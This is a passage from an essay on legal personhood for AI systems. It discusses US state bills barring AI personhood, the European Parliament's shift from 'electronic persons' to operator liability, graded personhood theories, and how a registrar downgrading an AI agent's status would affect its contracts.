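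Tennessee followed in April 2026. According to FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site, "person" in the state's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and any type of machine. The House approved the change by 93 votes to 2. In 2023, North Dakota considered a bar that would have covered even corporations, but it enacted only a general definition of "person". Liebman notes that this definition does not prohibit AI personhood.

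The most detailed text, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. It would void any marriage to an AI and any appointment of one as a company director, and attribute an AI's assets to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill was still in a House committee in August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. Oklahoma's House passed a bar by 94 votes to 2, but BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) lists it as dead since 14 May. Missouri's AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act also died that month, according to Ungovr, which tracks state AI law.

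None of these texts depends on what a system can do. Ohio's bill would apply whether or not people call a system artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. It defines "emergent properties" as behaviour that nobody specifically programmed, but never uses the term again.

None of them provides for review either. Tony Rost makes the same point about nine states in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Rost suggests either a ten-year sunset clause or a requirement that the legislature review the bar if a body such as the National Academies finds that scientific understanding of AI's cognitive states has materially changed. Rost cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25 to 30% chance that AI would have some form of "inner experience" within ten years.

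More practically, the bars' supporters worry that companies will blame their software for accidents. Preventing this doesn't require a permanent statement about consciousness. Ohio's bill separately makes the owner or user responsible for harm an AI causes, and that section would work equally well without the one on sentience. Supporters would also lose little if the bars had an expiry date. AI systems would still not be legal persons if the personhood bar expired, though a court would be free to consider the question. By contrast, professionals' duties under Utah's disclosure act will end if that act expires.

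Britain has both a standing committee on animal welfare and a law that says which animals qualify. Rost, who offers this system as a model, describes it as only a committee that advises Parliament. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers vertebrates, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapods such as crabs. A minister can add other invertebrates by regulation but can't remove any animal, whereas officials could only shrink the FRONTIER Act's tier. Adding a species by mistake does little harm, since the British act mainly requires ministers to answer the committee's reports, but mistakenly giving an AI system the power to own property could do much more.

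### The European Parliament's electronic persons

In January 2017 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee backed a report that raised the possibility of making some robots "electronic persons", according to The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be ‘electronic persons‘*. Members wanted the EU to consider this status in the long term for "the most sophisticated autonomous robots", to clarify who was responsible for damage the robots caused, as FIAMC's *Robots* reports. In February the full Parliament adopted a resolution that kept the idea as one option for the Commission to study. The resolution had no legal force, because Parliament can only ask the Commission to propose a law.

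The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) treats autonomy as a matter of degree. The more autonomous a robot is, the harder it is to regard it as someone's tool, and existing liability rules may fail if nobody can trace its actions to a particular human. Parliament had the same worry about machines that choose their own trading partners, negotiate terms and conclude contracts.

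Parliament wanted the Commission to propose a common definition of a "smart autonomous robot". Such a robot would gain autonomy through sensors or by exchanging data, adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, have "at least a minor physical support" and not be alive. The ability to learn from experience was optional. The Commission would also set the criteria for which advanced robots needed to register, and a new EU agency might keep the register. But Parliament did not say who would decide which robots were sophisticated enough for electronic personality, or by what test.

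The criterion that a smart robot must have a physical support is outdated. An AI agent that runs in a data centre and negotiates by email arguably has no physical support of its own, so it might not count as a smart robot, although it is now the kind of system most likely to make contracts.

The European Parliament changed its position in October 2020. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) states that it is "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system, and the law can make those people liable even if nobody can trace the specific decision that caused the harm.

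Parliament instead proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for operators of high-risk autonomous systems. The Commission would review the list of these systems at least every six months and amend it by delegated act, with advice from a standing committee of national experts and stakeholders. Parliament was therefore willing to let officials move a system between tiers when the tier determined the operator's liability. An operator whose system joined the list would face a stricter rule and need insurance, but nobody would lose a contract or property.

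### Personhood by degrees

Legal scholars disagree about whether personhood comes in degrees. The orthodox theory, as Liebman calls it, holds that anything with legal rights or duties is a legal person. The rival bundle theory, developed by the legal philosopher Visa Kurki, treats personhood as a cluster of separate elements, such as owning property, suing and being liable, so something can have a few of these without the rest.

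Diana Mocanu's *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems* (2022) develops a "gradient theory" of personhood from the bundle theory and the German concept of partial legal capacity, under which an entity can hold some rights without being a full legal person. In Germany, for instance, an unborn child can inherit if it is later born alive. Mocanu argues that partial capacity could suit AI systems if lawyers accept the bundle theory. Leibo and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), also want to separate the elements of the bundle. They argue that society could give an AI enough status for its trading partners to have someone to hold to account, without first settling whether it is conscious.

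Moving a system between grades would then mean adding or removing particular powers. It is unclear how much of this Utah's bar forbids. Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as "the legal rights and obligations" of an individual or another kind of person, such as a company. A court would have to decide whether one narrow power, such as holding a bank account, amounted to legal personhood. During the debate on the bill, Senator Michael Kennedy suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake specific rights without making it a person. If the same is true of AI, the lowest grades might already be lawful in Utah.

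### What a downgrade would disturb

When the European Commission puts a model in the systemic-risk tier, the developer takes on new duties, but its existing contracts stay valid. Taking away an AI system's legal status would be more disruptive. The system could no longer own the goods it had bought or owe the money it had promised, so its trading partners, creditors and anyone it had injured might have nobody to claim from. Even raising a system's legal status could hurt outsiders. If a robot became solely responsible for the damage it caused, anyone it later injured might have to claim from the robot's small fund instead of its wealthy owner.

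Suppose the law lets a registered purchasing agent make contracts of up to €10,000 in its own name, backed by its own fund. The agent has €100,000 in cash, its customers owe it another €120,000, and it owes 40 suppliers €180,000, an average of €4,500 each. Its operator then installs a new model. The registrar finds the new model too easy to trick and cancels the agent's power to hold property and make contracts.

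If the law provides no transition, the suppliers lose their debtor. Suppose the law also copied Ohio's rule assigning an AI's assets to the person responsible for it, but had no matching rule for debts. The operator would receive €220,000 in cash and receivables, instead of the €40,000 left after paying the suppliers. It could therefore profit by deliberately installing a model that would fail the registrar's test.

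The law could instead protect contracts made before the downgrade and forbid new ones. The suppliers would then be paid in full if the customers paid. The model that failed the test shouldn't complete the remaining contracts, but a human administrator could, much as a liquidator winds up a company. Legislators would also need to decide whether each monthly order under a standing agreement counts as a new contract.

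Some suppliers would sign contracts after the downgrade without knowing about it. German commercial law deals with a similar problem. For 15 days after the register publishes a change to a company's details, the company can't rely on the change against an outsider who proves that they neither knew nor should have known about it. An agent that made 200 contracts a day would make 3,000 in that time. A register of AI systems would therefore need faster notice, perhaps by having suppliers' software check an agent's status before every contract.

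A court could draw finer distinctions. A judge could uphold a contract with an honest supplier and refuse to enforce one with a supplier who had exploited the new model's weakness. But few suppliers would sue over €4,500 if the case might cost more than that. A ruling could also reach further back than the registrar's decision. If the judge held that the updated model was never the system the registrar had approved, every contract since the update could be challenged.

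Courts can limit such effects. In 2001 Germany's Federal Court of Justice recognised that an ordinary civil-law partnership could hold rights and duties in its own name. Two years later it held that people who join a partnership are personally liable for its earlier debts, but it applied this rule only to people who joined after the decision, because earlier joiners had relied on the old one.

Protecting existing contracts is the best default of the three, and courts can settle disputes about which contracts qualify. The suppliers would still depend on the agent's fund. The law could make the operator guarantee the agent's debts, but then the agent's separate status would add little to the operator liability that Parliament preferred in 2020.

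The example assumes that legal status is a commercial tool. If an AI system had legal protection because it could suffer, paying its suppliers would not make up for taking that protection away. The registrar would need evidence that the updated model could no longer suffer, and there is no accepted test for that.

### Who should decide

The argument against delegating these decisions is that legal status is so basic, determining who can own things and go to court, that elected representatives should settle it. American judges have often said this when refusing to recognise animals as persons, as New York's highest court did in the 2022 case of Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. EU law also limits the delegation of essential choices, so the Commission could hardly create electronic persons by delegated act.

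The reply is that officials and judges already decide questions of legal status every day. A registrar creates a company when its founders file the right documents, and can strike it off if it stops filing. Courts decide whether a person with dementia can still make a contract. Liebman adds that legislatures have handled nonhuman personhood badly. The sponsor of Idaho's bar on such personhood admitted that nobody in the state was seeking it, and warned of a planned brothel in Texas whose robots would have workers' rights. Utah's Senate passed that state's bar without debate. Liebman concludes that judges should decide such claims themselves instead of leaving them to legislators.

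The carelessness of two legislatures is weak evidence that judges would do better. The comparison with companies is also limited, because a registrar checks a company's paperwork without assessing its intelligence. A registrar for AI would have to choose tests and pass marks, and could change which systems qualified by changing either. The comparison with dementia is closer, because a court has to assess what someone can do, but that person remains a legal person whatever the court decides.

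The reply therefore supports delegating decisions about individual systems more than delegating the criteria. A legislature could decide whether AI systems may have any status, which powers belong to each grade, and what happens to contracts after a downgrade. A registrar could then test individual systems, with a right of appeal to a court. In Utah, neither the registrar nor the court could grant an AI system legal personhood until the legislature changed the law.
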